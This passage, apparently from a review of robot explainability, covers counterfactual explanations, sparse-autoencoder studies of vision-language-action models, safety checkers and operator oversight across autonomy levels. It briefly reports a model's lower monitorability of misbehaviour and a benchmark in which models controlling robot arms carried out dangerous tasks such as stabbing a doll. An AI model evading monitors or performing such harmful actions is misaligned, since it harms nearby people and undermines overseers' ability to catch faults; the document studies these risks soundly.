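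This last step avoids the main weakness of surrogates. The tree is only used to find a situation, and the action comes from the network, so the answer is true of the network even if the tree is wrong. If the tree is inaccurate, the method can still miss a smaller change that would have been enough. Each answer took 0.036 seconds for the ship and 0.21 seconds for the simpler problem of balancing a pendulum, which is fast enough to use while the robot is running.

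A counterfactual explanation can be correct but useless if it describes a physically impossible state. In the pendulum example, the network receives the position of the free end as two coordinates, x and y. Suppose the pendulum is 1 metre long and its end is at x = 0.6 and y = 0.8. A counterfactual that changes as little as possible might begin "if x had been 0.5". With y still at 0.8, the end would be only 0.94 metres from the pivot, so the pendulum would have to shrink. Gjærum and colleagues recommend describing the pendulum by its angle instead, or adding its length to the search as a constraint.

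Physical constraints are much harder to specify for images. Changing a few pixels rarely produces another physically possible scene, so researchers have to add or remove whole objects with an image editor. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses images edited this way to study a driving model, and warns that imperfect edits can distort the results. If a model brakes less after a pedestrian is edited out, the reason may be the missing pedestrian or a smudge that the edit left on the road.

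Users may also want to know what would have *happened* if the robot had acted differently. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system that answers such questions about learned controllers. A user can ask about a different action at one moment, a style of behaviour described in words, or a completely different control strategy. For the broader questions, a language model writes the alternative as a program, and a simulator runs it. The answer helps a user judge whether the robot's choice was good, but it doesn't explain why the network made that choice.

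Readable controllers are easier to explain. Many robots run on behaviour trees, which are branching plans of conditions and actions written by engineers. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) presents a method that builds a cause-and-effect model from the tree's structure and searches that model to answer "why" questions in real time. The method doesn't need to imitate the controller, because the controller's logic is already readable.

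### Splitting the network's activity into features

Since a VLA's inputs are hard to describe, some researchers study its internal activity instead. At each layer, the network represents its current situation as a list of numbers. In π0.5's action expert, the part that generates movements, the list has 1,024 entries. A single entry usually contributes to many unrelated computations, so engineers can't assign it one meaning.

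A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network that rewrites this list as a combination of features, with only a few of them active at a time. Let h be the list:

```
features:  z  = the 64 or so largest values of (W · h + b), the rest set to 0
rebuilt:   ĥ  = D · z + c
edited:    h' = h + (α − 1) × zᵢ × dᵢ
```

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the rebuilt list as close as possible to the original. Because so few features are used at once, each one tends to capture a recurring pattern. The third line changes feature i while the robot is running, where zᵢ is the feature's current strength and dᵢ is the feature's column in D. Setting α to 0 switches the feature off, and setting it to 2 doubles the feature's strength.

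Researchers can often name a feature in a language model by looking at the texts that activate it. A robot's features have no such texts, so in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tie the features to events in the robot's movement. They group similar turning points in the gripper's path into events such as a grasp or a release. Then they rank the features by how sharply their activity changes at these events, switch off the top features one at a time and run the robot again.

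The researchers tested two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0.5, on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. The table shows success rates, with ranges where they tested several layers.

| Part of the model | No change | Top event feature off | Random feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision-language part | 97% | 94–96% | 96% |
| π0.5, action expert | 96.4% | 0–15% | 73–96% |

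The event ranking worked on OpenVLA, where its top features mattered more than random features or features that were simply very active. Switching off a single feature in π0.5's vision-language part made almost no difference. In the action expert, switching off almost any highly active feature stopped the robot from completing its tasks, whether or not the feature was related to an event. Jin and colleagues conclude that the action expert is sensitive in general. The result shows that these features are necessary, but it doesn't show what they represent.

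Amplifying a feature was sometimes more informative. With one feature at 1.5 times its usual strength, the simulated robot lifted a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher and still succeeded in all 30 trials. An engineer could use such a feature to make an arm clear an obstacle. But this feature came from the random sample, not from the ranking.

When a real robot arm had to approach red or yellow chips, weakening some features in a late layer left the gripper further from the requested colour. Jin and colleagues kept these changes small because a badly chosen strength can cause large, sudden movements that endanger people nearby. This makes the strongest tests of an explanation the most dangerous to run on a real robot.

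A sparse autoencoder can also reproduce a controller's internal activity almost perfectly and still lose information the robot needs. When Jin and colleagues replaced the activity in OpenVLA's first and middle layers with the autoencoders' reconstructions, success fell to about zero, even though the reconstructions captured 91% to 99.9% of the variation. OpenVLA picks each part of a movement from 256 fixed steps, so a small error can select the wrong step, and the errors add up. π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, kept its success rate of over 95%.

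*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* reports a similar gap between what a feature represents and what it controls. Its autoencoder recovered the car's intended route with 98.3% accuracy, but some features that responded to things in the image had no clear effect on braking. The study tested the model only on recorded data, so the model's choices never affected the next camera image.

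### Replaying one task in another scene

The largest study of VLAs from the inside is by Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. They ran more than 420,000 trials with five VLAs and, for comparison, a model that takes no instructions. Besides switching features off, they replaced whole layers of activity:

1. Record the network's activity while the robot successfully performs task A.
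2. Put the robot in a different scene with the instruction for task B.
3. At every step, overwrite the activity in selected layers with the recording from task A.
4. Check whether the resulting movement is closer to the one for task A or the one for task B.

Suppose task A was picking up a cup. If the recorded activity represents "pick up the cup", the arm should look for a cup in the new scene. If it represents a path to a fixed place, the arm should go to where the cup was.

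| Model | Movements closer to task A | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 0.0% |

π0.5 reproduced the movements of task A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. Random activity of the same strength had no such effect. Grant and colleagues conclude that these models learn movements tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain why they fail when someone moves an object slightly. In one of their examples, a robot that had learned to put a can of soup in a basket dropped it off the table after they moved the basket by 5 centimetres.

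However, part of the 99.6% is due to the method. The researchers overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, and activity this close to the output largely determines the movement. Replaying that activity would probably reproduce the old movement even if the model had worked out the path from the camera images.

Grant and colleagues' tests on a real arm support the same conclusion. They moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its place in the recording. When they replayed the recorded activity, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed its gripper on empty air or on whatever else was there. Without the replay, the same model moved the arm to the object's new position, so it was using the camera images to find the object, at least on this arm and for a shift of this size. It had probably already computed the object's position by the last layers. The evidence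 for brittle behaviour comes more from ordinary tests in which things were moved, such as the one with the basket, than from the replay.

Such results also carry over poorly to the other models. A rate of 50% would mean the movements were closer to task A as often as to task B, so the replay ruined SmolVLA's performance without making it repeat the old task. X-VLA's 99.8% excludes the 60% of steps that were about equally close to both tasks.

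Tools for studying one VLA may not work on another. Wulff and Cangelosi wanted to find the layers where the instruction affects the movement. The reliable way is to alter the instruction, restore the original activity in one layer and measure how the output changes, but this takes a separate run for each layer. A faster method uses gradients to estimate the effects for all layers at once. For GR00T N1.7, a later version of NVIDIA's model, the estimates correlated with the measured effects at 0.946. For π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, so an engineer who used only the faster method on π0.5 would have learned almost nothing about which layers mattered.

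### A robot that reaches for the wrong object

A robot that picks up the tomato sauce when asked may be following the instruction, or, if the sauce was the target every time this scene appeared in training, it may be responding to the scene alone. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) separated these two explanations by keeping the scene the same and asking for a different object that was also visible and within reach.

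They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. These are the results in simulation:

| Model | Success with the usual instruction | Went for the usual object after a new request | Completed the new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 86.5% | 11.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5% | 96.5% | 0.5% |
| FastWAM | 100.0% | 98.3% | 0.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6% | 96.3% | 1.3% |

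The two VLAs did the same on real robots. π0.5 went for the usual object in 80.8% of trials and completed the new request in only 5.8%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 94.2% and 3.3%.

One possible reason is that the new instruction gets lost inside the network. To test this, Jiang and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to identify the requested object from the internal activity of the two VLAs. The probe was right almost every time. This test is easier than it sounds, because the probe used the activity at the words of the instruction, which include the object's name. But it does show that the network still has the information, so the failure must come later, when the network turns it into movement.

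Their other measurements describe this later stage but don't prove a cause. On the real robots, the instruction accounted for about 10% of the measured contributions to π0.5's movements and 13.5% of those to GR00T N1.7's. In one example, the researchers changed the request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the words "BBQ sauce" stayed on the tomato sauce. Instructions that named the same object produced similar activity in π0.5 before fine-tuning, but afterwards the middle layers responded similarly to instructions given in the same scene.

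The models do use language to some extent. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on tasks where the scene alone shows the target, and from 98.0% to 11.7% on tasks where the scene fits several goals. Grant and colleagues found the same pattern with empty instructions. When they told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials.

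Wulff and Cangelosi compared different ways of changing the instruction. Reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right", had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both VLAs. Naming an object that was not in the scene had much less effect. They measured only predicted movements on recorded data, so their results show that the wording affects these predictions, but not that the robot would act correctly.

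*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports a different failure, in which the π models respond to a new request but go to where the requested object stood in training, even if it is now somewhere else. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) also found that altered instructions made a robot switch to another familiar behaviour, often the wrong one. In one of its tests, the robot picked the wrong object but followed that object when it moved, so the robot was still using the camera.

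These findings seem to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' result for π0.5. The type of task may explain part of the difference. Training does little to make a model use the instruction if each scene has only one target, and more if the same scene comes with many tasks. The studies also fine-tuned or tested different versions of the models, so it is unclear how much each factor contributes.

A designer needs to tell these failures apart because each has a different remedy. A robot that infers the task from the scene needs training data that pairs the same scene with different requests, while one that goes to the requested object's old place needs data in which the objects move around. Neither problem is visible in a 98% success rate on the usual test. A company that sees only that figure may even decide to use the robot in a shop, where customers ask for different things from the same shelf.

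However, Jiang and colleagues found the failure by changing one word in the instruction and watching what the robot did, without looking inside the models. Any company can do this in an afternoon. They then analyzed the models' activity, which ruled out one explanation, that the request had disappeared. A designer with limited time should start with well-chosen changes to the test. Internal analysis is worth the effort once there is a specific failure to explain.

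This applies especially to companies that fine-tune a general model on recordings of their own application. Such recordings often show one task in one place, which lets a model succeed without following instructions.

### Explanations for engineers and for bystanders

Most of these methods are meant for people who can change the robot. Sagar and colleagues write that their explanations are for engineers and legislators who audit a model, not for the robot's everyday users. An engineer who learns that a network avoids dark objects can collect images of pale ones and retrain it. A pedestrian could use the explanation only to keep out of the robot's way, provided they received it in time.

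The boats' explanations come closest to what a non-specialist could use, because they are short sentences about named behaviours. The software can give them because it chooses among six behaviours that already have names. π0.5's written subtasks are just as short, but its action expert then outputs dozens of small movements per second, most of which have no name. A map of important patches takes 5 seconds to compute, and the arm has finished the movement by then.

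## Robots that combine readable and opaque parts

A robot that needs a large network can still be partly readable if its designer leaves only some of the decisions to the network. Four common designs put the boundary in different places:

| Design | What a person can read | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Learned perception with written rules | Why the robot chose this manoeuvre, given what it detected | Why it detected those things |
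| Network with a safety checker | Why the checker stepped in | Everything the network does the rest of the time |
| Model that writes a plan before moving | The plan | Where the plan came from, and how it becomes movement |
| Language model that issues commands or code | Each command or program | Why the model chose it |

### Learned perception with written rules

In a modular self-driving car, networks turn camera, radar and laser readings into a list of objects. Planning software uses the list to choose a manoeuvre and a path, and a classical controller works the steering and pedals. Bellone, Sell and Soe (2025), in *Glass-Box Automated Driving*, recommend this division, with rules for decisions such as changing lanes and deep learning for detecting objects. A lane-change rule might be as short as this:

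```
if slower_vehicle_ahead and gap_on_left > 40 metres:   change lane
otherwise:                                             stay in lane
```

The rule and its inputs faithfully explain why the car moved left: it detected a slow truck ahead and a gap of 52 metres. But the 52-metre estimate came from the perception network, which nobody can read, so the explanation doesn't show whether the estimate was correct.

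Bellone and colleagues want readable parts mainly because they help with debugging. A car can make a poor decision because a sensor was wrong, its model is too crude, the situation is new, or conditions are outside its training. With one large network, engineers usually respond by adding more training data, whereas in a modular car they can check, for example, whether a truck was on the object list. Bellone and colleagues don't accept generated text explanations as a substitute, since these can sound plausible without reflecting how the car actually made its decision. They also concede that a completely readable car is probably impractical on real roads.

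The alternative is end-to-end learning, which trains a single network to turn sensor readings into driving commands. The argument for it is that someone has to decide what goes on the object list, and later rules can't use anything left out. If the list holds only positions and speeds, for example, the rules can't take into account that a pedestrian is looking at a phone. A network trained as a whole can pass on any information that improves the driving. It can also learn which perception errors matter, while a separately trained detector may treat missing a bush and missing a child as equal mistakes. Bellone and colleagues see the same weakness in current detectors, but want to fix it within the modular design.

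Their paper contains no measurements, and the available comparisons on other robots have mixed results. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on robots that search for objects, where end-to-end systems did well in simulation but modular ones did better in the real world. In a robot-arm test by the data company Toloka, the opaque model did better. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in September 2026, first wrote a modular program that found objects with a segmentation network, built a 3D scene and planned the arm's path. The program succeeded in 60% of scenes with one object and one container, but only 30% when the robot had to pick a named object out of three and put it in the right one of two containers. When Astra steered the same arm directly from the images, it succeeded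 90% of the time on this harder test.

With 20 scenes per test, that is 6 successes against 18, too large a gap to be due to chance. But one engineer can write such a program in a couple of evenings, by Toropov's estimate, so it is a weak representative of modular design. The program was good at identifying the right object and failed mostly on cases nobody had anticipated, such as clamps, which have an unusual shape. More work on the grasping rules would probably narrow the gap. A car would need far more rules, because the unanticipated cases include everything other road users might do.

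### A checker that can override the network

A designer can also let an opaque network control the robot and add a small program that takes over when the robot gets close to danger. Control engineers call this a Simplex architecture. It needs a simple backup action that is known to be safe, and a rule for switching to it early enough.

Suppose a wheeled delivery robot can accelerate at 1 m/s² and brake at 2 m/s². The checker runs ten times a second, and the brakes take another tenth of a second to act. In the worst case, the network therefore has 0.2 seconds after a successful check before braking starts. The rule could be:

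```
v      = speed + 0.2                     (highest possible speed when braking starts)
needed = 0.2 × v + v² / 4 + 0.3          (metres)

if distance_ahead ≤ needed:    brake to a stop
otherwise:                     carry out the network's command
```

The first term of `needed` is the distance covered before the brakes act, the second is the braking distance, and the third is a margin. At 1.3 m/s, v is 1.5 and the robot needs 1.16 metres. If the check passes, there will still be room to stop at the next check, whatever the network does in between. So as long as the distance reading and the braking figures are right, the network can't drive the robot into a stationary object ahead, however badly it was trained.

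The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers about 1.5 metres in the 0.95 seconds the robot takes to stop, so the checker would need 2.68 metres instead of 1.16. A laser scanner may miss a glass door. If a network estimates the distance from camera images, the checker is no longer independent of the part it is supposed to guard against. Stopping must also be safe, which it is for a delivery robot on a flat pavement but not for a humanoid mid-step.

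Designers also have to decide when to hand control back to the network. If the network regained control as soon as the reading rose above the threshold, it could drive at the same box again, and the robot would creep forward and brake repeatedly. To avoid this, designers can require a larger distance before the network takes over again, or ask a person to release the robot.

The checker's log might contain the line "braked: 1.10 metres free, 1.16 needed". This is a complete and faithful explanation of the stop, but it doesn't explain why the network was driving towards a box, so it doesn't help an engineer fix that. On a day when the checker never intervenes, the log is empty, even though the network made every decision.

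A checker also prevents only the harms that its rule can express. Leong (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times*, reports on a safety benchmark in which leading models controlling a robot arm carried out dangerous tasks up to 97% of the time. An arm could stab a doll while staying within its limits on speed, force and workspace. To prevent this, the checker would have to recognise a knife and a doll, which would require its own perception network. Bellone and colleagues ask how engineers could build a "validation governor" from the laws of physics but leave the question open. Engineers can use physics to calculate braking distances and contact forces, but not to determine what the robot should not do.

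### Writing the plan down first

Some models write down what they are about to do, as π0.5 does with its subtasks. Astra can attach a short note to each command. An operator who reads "pick up the knife" could intervene before the arm moves, provided the text appears early enough and corresponds to the movement.

Reasoning before each movement does seem to help, up to a point. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, tested Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, and varied how hard the model reasoned before each command. Scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit:

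| Reasoning effort | Overall score | Precision tasks | Memory tasks | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33.3 | 5.3 | 52.9 | $4.49 |
| Medium | 38.0 | 25.0 | 49.6 | $4.94 |
| High | 37.4 | 17.2 | 67.3 | $5.16 |

Raising the effort setting from low to medium increased the overall score by almost five points, and raising it to high added nothing. The results for each group of tasks come from fewer episodes and vary erratically, so the apparent benefit for memory tasks could be chance. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons, not what it writes for an operator, so the gain is not evidence that a readable note improves the movement.

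Waiting for the model also slows the robot. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that Astra pauses for seconds at a time before its next move. RoboDojo allows 500 control steps, or 20 seconds of movement. If the arm stops after every 20 steps so the model can process a new observation, and each pause takes four seconds, the robot spends 100 seconds waiting for 20 seconds of motion. Benchmark results may not include this delay. In its own tests, for example, Anthropic paused the simulator between model calls to measure what the models could do if they were fast enough.

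A robot arm putting blocks in a bowl can pause, but a legged robot that pauses falls over. 虎嗅's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes an attempt to have Astra control a four-legged robot directly at 50 commands per second. It lasted five seconds because the model could not keep up. NVIDIA makes the same point about cars, where reasoning has to run fast enough on the onboard hardware. At 50 km/h, a car travels 28 metres during two seconds of reasoning.

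Whether the text drives the movement is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on which is written first. A language model produces its output piece by piece, and each piece can depend only on what comes before it, so a note written after the command can't have influenced that command. A note written first could have, but the movement may already have been determined without it. An engineer can test this by editing the note and letting the model continue. If "pick up the cup" becomes "pick up the plate" and the arm still goes for the cup, the note did not determine the movement. As a check, rewording the note without changing its meaning should not change the movement.

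π0.5's subtask has a better claim to be a cause, because the user's command can affect the movement only through it. But the action expert may also act on the images alone. The fine-tuned π0.5 that kept going for the usual object after a new request shows how easily a familiar scene can outweigh words, although that test changed the user's request and not the model's own text.

Written reasoning also does not necessarily become more revealing as models improve. OpenAI states that Astra has lower monitorability than the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer is less able to detect misbehaviour from what Astra does and writes.

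### Commands and code from a general language model

People often describe Astra as writing code to control robots. In the largest test of its control of an arm, it wrote none. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, ran it 2,100 times on RoboDojo, without any robot-specific training, in a loop like this:

1. The model receives three camera images, the measured positions of both arms, the number of steps left and the text of the episode so far.
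2. It must either give up or call a tool named move_eef, with numbers for where one or both grippers should go, how they should be turned and how far they should open.
3. Conventional software rejects an invalid target with an error message. For a valid one, it works out the joint angles and plans a path.
4. The arm follows the path, and the next message tells the model how far the gripper ended up from its target.

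A decision might look like this (with invented numbers):

```
note:     The cup is left of the plate. Move above it first.
command:  move_eef, left arm, position (0.32, 0.15, 0.21), gripper open
```

A person can read the command and predict where the gripper will go, and an engineer can inspect the path planner, which is ordinary software. But neither can tell why the model located the cup at 0.32 and 0.15, or why it selected the cup as the target.

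Astra succeeded in 22.5% of trials, ahead of all 40 specialised policies on the public leaderboard, the best of which reached 19.3%. The older GPT-5.5 managed 0.9% with the same software, so the readable parts of the loop don't explain Astra's result. Astra pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of trials, a task on which no specialised policy reached 1%, but it never succeeded at a tile game that the best policy completed 90% of the time. In one recorded episode of that game, Astra failed even though it had identified the correct tile, so an operator reading along would have found nothing wrong with its choice.

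Astra also outperforms specialised models on RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra scored 57.1% at the standard budget and 69.2% at ten times that budget, compared with 28.0% for π0.5, the best VLA in the comparison. Physical precision is still its weak point. According to 虎嗅, Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

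A model can control a robot through programs when it works inside a coding agent, software that lets it write and run code. *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026) reports an NVIDIA study on RoboLab in which Astra scored 74.8% with a coding agent and 66.3% when it generated the actions directly. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid through coding agents. Each model had five practice episodes per task, then faced ten new scenes with only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, all the models together put a total of five dishes in the rack.

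The saved files are useful for explainability because, before the robot enters a new room, an engineer can read what the model learned from practice. Code that the model writes and runs on the spot is more useful for investigating an accident than for preventing one. It can also be unreliable. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* reports that in a test called CaP-X, none of twelve leading models matched the reliability of human-written robot programs in a single attempt.

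SenseTime's SenseNova-RoboRSI-27B decides whether to call a VLA or write code for the arm, and adjusts its approach to the results. DoNews' *商汤发布机器人视觉语言模型SenseNova-RoboRSI-27B正式版* (2026), a machine-written news item, gives its RoboDojo score as 34.7, compared with 29.0 for Astra in Zhang and colleagues' test. A person can read any code the model writes, but when it calls the VLA, the record contains little more than the call. Either way, the record doesn't show why the model chose code or the VLA, and that choice determines how much of the episode anyone can follow.

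Combining readable and opaque parts can be worthwhile for performance alone. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, Galbot Team (2026) combined Astra with π0.5, a learned policy. Astra corrected targets and prepared contact, while π0.5, the part nobody can read, handled the contact itself, where Astra is weakest. The pair succeeded in 48% of trials on a subset of RoboDojo, which is hard to compare with Astra's 22.5% because only a subset was used.

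Replacing coordinates with named skills such as "grasp the cup" could make the commands more meaningful, but it has not improved performance so far. In Wang and colleagues' tests, named skills scored 34.6, which was within the noise of the score for coordinates and below the 38.0 for coordinates with a time limit on each motion. When Toropov made Astra choose among preset motions from their descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of the easy scenes, less than half the rate of the program it had written. A fixed vocabulary is easy to read because it leaves out details, but a successful grasp depends on some of those details.

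### One explainer for each module

A robot made of several parts also needs a way to decide which part an explanation should come from. A user who asks "Why didn't you bring it?" doesn't know whether the planner or the wheels failed. Love and colleagues' HEXAR system gives every module its own explainer and adds a selector that forwards the question to one of them.

They tried it on a TIAGo, a wheeled home robot with an arm. One language model explained faults in the plan, and another read the navigation logs. A cause-and-effect model explained the skill of asking people for help, and a fixed sentence explained the one way speech could fail. The last explainer ranked the ingredients behind a pizza recommendation. If a skill has failed or the plan is invalid, the selector picks the explainer for that part. Otherwise, a language model picks one based on the wording of the question.

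The researchers set up 20 situations with known causes, such as a blocked route or a robot still plugged into its charger. With three versions of the task and three of the question, this gave 180 cases. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that received all the same logs, and with a version that ran all five explainers and merged the answers:

| System | Gave the true cause | Said something false | True cause and nothing false | Average time |
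|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.73 s |
| All five explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.05 s |
| Single explainer | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.86 s |

The merged version usually found the true cause but added false claims. When the robot couldn't drive because it was charging, the explanation correctly included that reason but also falsely claimed that the robot's plan had been wrong. The planner's explainer was the main source of these false claims. The single explainer did worst on the help-seeking skill, where the cause-and-effect model had a clear advantage, and about as well as HEXAR on several of the simpler modules.

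One limitation is that three of the researchers judged the answers themselves, although they weren't told which system had produced each answer and rarely disagreed. A bigger limitation is that the robot's skills were mostly conventional software, and the pizza recommender was a decision tree. The results support sending a question to a specialised explainer when it has something definite to look up. They don't show that HEXAR could explain a VLA, whose explainer would have all the difficulties of post-hoc methods.

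### What gets lost at the joins

When designers connect two modules, they also decide what information the first will withhold from the second. Suppose a car's detector passes on objects only when its confidence is above 0.6, and it assigns 0.55 to a half-hidden child. The planner receives data showing an empty road and keeps the car's speed. The detector may have met its accuracy target, and the planner followed its rules. The planner's log records that the road was clear, which is a readable and faithful account of the planner's decision but useless for diagnosing the failure, because it doesn't show that the detector discarded the child.

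The engineers could pass on uncertain objects with their confidence scores and make the car slow down for them. The rules would then get longer, because they have to cover every level of confidence for every kind of object. A short object list is easy to read but loses information. A network loses less by passing thousands of unnamed numbers to the next layer, but people can't read them. Engineers therefore still have to trade performance against explainability when they decide what one module passes to the next, even if they have already chosen the modules.

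Wang and colleagues' experiments show how much a poor connection between a robot's parts can reduce its performance. They kept Astra and the path planner unchanged and altered mainly what passed between them. The original software dropped all but the last two sets of images. Keeping the whole episode, in a session of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, raised the score from 29.7 to 34.7. Adding depth images, even inaccurate ones estimated from ordinary camera images, cut the number of times the gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16 in 42 episodes. With code for calculating 3D positions and no limit on the number of decisions, the score reached 50.3. Much of the problem was in the software around Astra, but an evaluator looking only at the original result could have concluded that Astra was bad at precise work.

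Other faults can't be attributed to a single module. The planner occasionally produced a path that swept the arm across the table, and the original software ran each path to the end before the model received another image. The model's target was reasonable, but the planner had no way to detect that the path was not. Wang and colleagues stopped every motion after 0.8 seconds to give the model a new image, instead of repairing the planner, and the score rose from 34.7 to 38.0. In one of Zhang and colleagues' episodes, Astra knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block. Astra had chosen the gripper's target position and the planner had chosen the path, but neither step ensured that the path was clear.

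A system with one explainer per module is poorly suited to such faults. HEXAR's only wrong selection in 180 cases involved one. The planner had left out the step of driving to the living room, and the user asked, "Why didn't you go to the living room?" No skill had failed, so the selector relied on the question's wording and chose the navigation explainer, which answered that it didn't have enough information. The HEXAR framework allows a selector to combine several explainers, and a fault shared between two modules would require this. But merging the answers also produced false statements in 32% of cases.

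Engineers can often locate such a fault by recording the messages passed between components and replaying the episode with one message corrected by hand. If the car brakes once the child is added to the object list, the planner's rules were adequate and the information was lost before it reached them. If the car still doesn't brake, either the rules are at fault or the planner needed information that the list has no field for.

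## How the degree of autonomy changes who needs an explanation, and what it does for them

How much a robot does without human approval determines who needs an explanation and what they can still do with it. An engineer can spend a week replaying an episode to locate a fault. An operator who has to approve the robot's next action may have a few seconds, and a pedestrian who meets a delivery robot at a corner has even less time and no screen.

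### Ten levels of autonomy

Researchers often describe autonomy with a ten-level scale from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The table applies the scale to a robot and adds what a person needs to know at each level.

| Level | What the robot does | What a person needs to know, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing about its decisions, because it makes none |
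| 2–4 | Suggests all the options, a few, or one | How the options differ, before choosing |
| 5 | Acts if a person approves | What it is about to do and why, before approving |
| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes in time | The same, before the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then reports | What it did, soon afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | What it did, whenever the question comes up |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | What it leaves out of its reports, before anyone relies on them |
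| 10 | Acts and ignores people | How it will behave, before deployment |

*Explainable Robotics in Human-Robot Interactions* (Setchi, Dehkordi and Khan, 2020) matches three of these levels to explanations: a set of alternatives at level 2, a tentative decision at level 5 and an account of past actions at level 8. The other entries in the right-hand column extend this idea. An explanation can still change the robot's next action up to level 6, but from level 7 on, nobody hears about an action until it is over.

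A single autonomy level can be too coarse a description, because a robot may be highly autonomous in one part of its work and not in another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore apply the levels separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, an arm may identify objects by itself but ask before picking one up. If the operator approves "pick up the plate" without seeing which object the arm has identified as the plate, the arm may pick up a bowl. A camera image with the chosen object outlined would let the operator see the error. When a robot asks for approval, its explanation should therefore also cover the automatic steps that led to the proposal.

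Autonomy can also change during a job, such as when a robot hands control to a person. *Who's in charge here?* (Methnani, 2024), a survey of robots with variable autonomy, warns that badly timed changes can cause errors, conflicts over control and frustration, which can lead people to stop using the robot. When taking over, the person needs to know what the robot was doing and was about to do, because its arm may be holding something.

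### Operators, supervisors, bystanders and investigators

An operator can't approve every movement of a robot that receives 50 movement steps per second, but can approve a subtask such as "pick up the plate". The operator therefore needs a readable plan, but doesn't need to follow the motor control. Any explanation also has to arrive before the operator must decide. If the operator has three seconds to veto a subtask, a map of important image patches that takes five seconds to compute would arrive too late.

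Even where the law requires a person to oversee the robot, that person can prevent harm only if they can tell bad proposals from good ones. If 98 of 100 proposals are fine, the operator gets used to approving them. An explanation that sounds equally reasonable for the two bad proposals will not break that habit.

Someone who supervises a fleet instead has to work out which robots need attention. Suppose each robot needs help once an hour, and each problem takes three minutes to diagnose and fix. Twenty robots would fill the supervisor's hour, and some would have to wait when several stopped at once. Explanations that cut the three minutes to one would, in theory, let the same person supervise 60 robots. But the supervisor must also be able to interpret silence, because at level 9 a robot that sends no report may have had no problems or may have failed to notice one.

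Bystanders usually have no training, and they can't change the robot's settings. *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots* (Papagni and Koeszegi, 2022) says they need an explanation when they first meet the robot and when it does something unexpected. For the first meeting, the paper recommends basic information about what the robot is for and what it can and cannot do. Once people know a robot and it works reliably, further explanations may be unnecessary or even harmful.

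The same event can call for explanations of different lengths for different people. Setchi and colleagues imagine a robot that helps a person with dementia, notices that the person's speech is unclear and finds a set of dentures on the table. It tells the person, "You need your dentures to talk with your family," and gives the caregiver the whole chain of observations. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) notes that people find explanations given through a robot's body, such as gestures, easier to follow than purely verbal ones.

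An investigator has time and expertise but depends on what the robot recorded. For a VLA like π0.7, the log has to include the random noise used to generate each movement and the exact version of the model, or a replay may not reproduce what happened.

Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera (2024), in *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots*, reviewed 22 methods for producing explanations. One replays the robot's past behaviour so that a user can work out what happened, and another uses a language model to interpret the robot's logs. Only half of the methods work in real time; the rest could help an investigator but not an operator with a veto. Eighteen of the 22 were tested only in simulation, where it is much easier to record everything than on a real robot after a fall.

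### Autonomy pulls both ways

Suppose a robot chooses 10,000 actions a day, and ten would cause damage. An operator who checks every action and catches nine of the ten leaves one harmful action a day. If the company removes the operator, the robot must choose no more than one harmful action a day to cause no more harm than before. The company could reduce the number by using a stronger model, or by finding and removing faults before the robot starts work.

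Operators also deal with situations the robot can't handle, as when remote staff correct a laundry robot's folds. Without them, the robot has to cope with every odd garment itself. Each kind is rare, but there are many kinds, so more autonomy favours large, opaque networks trained on varied data.

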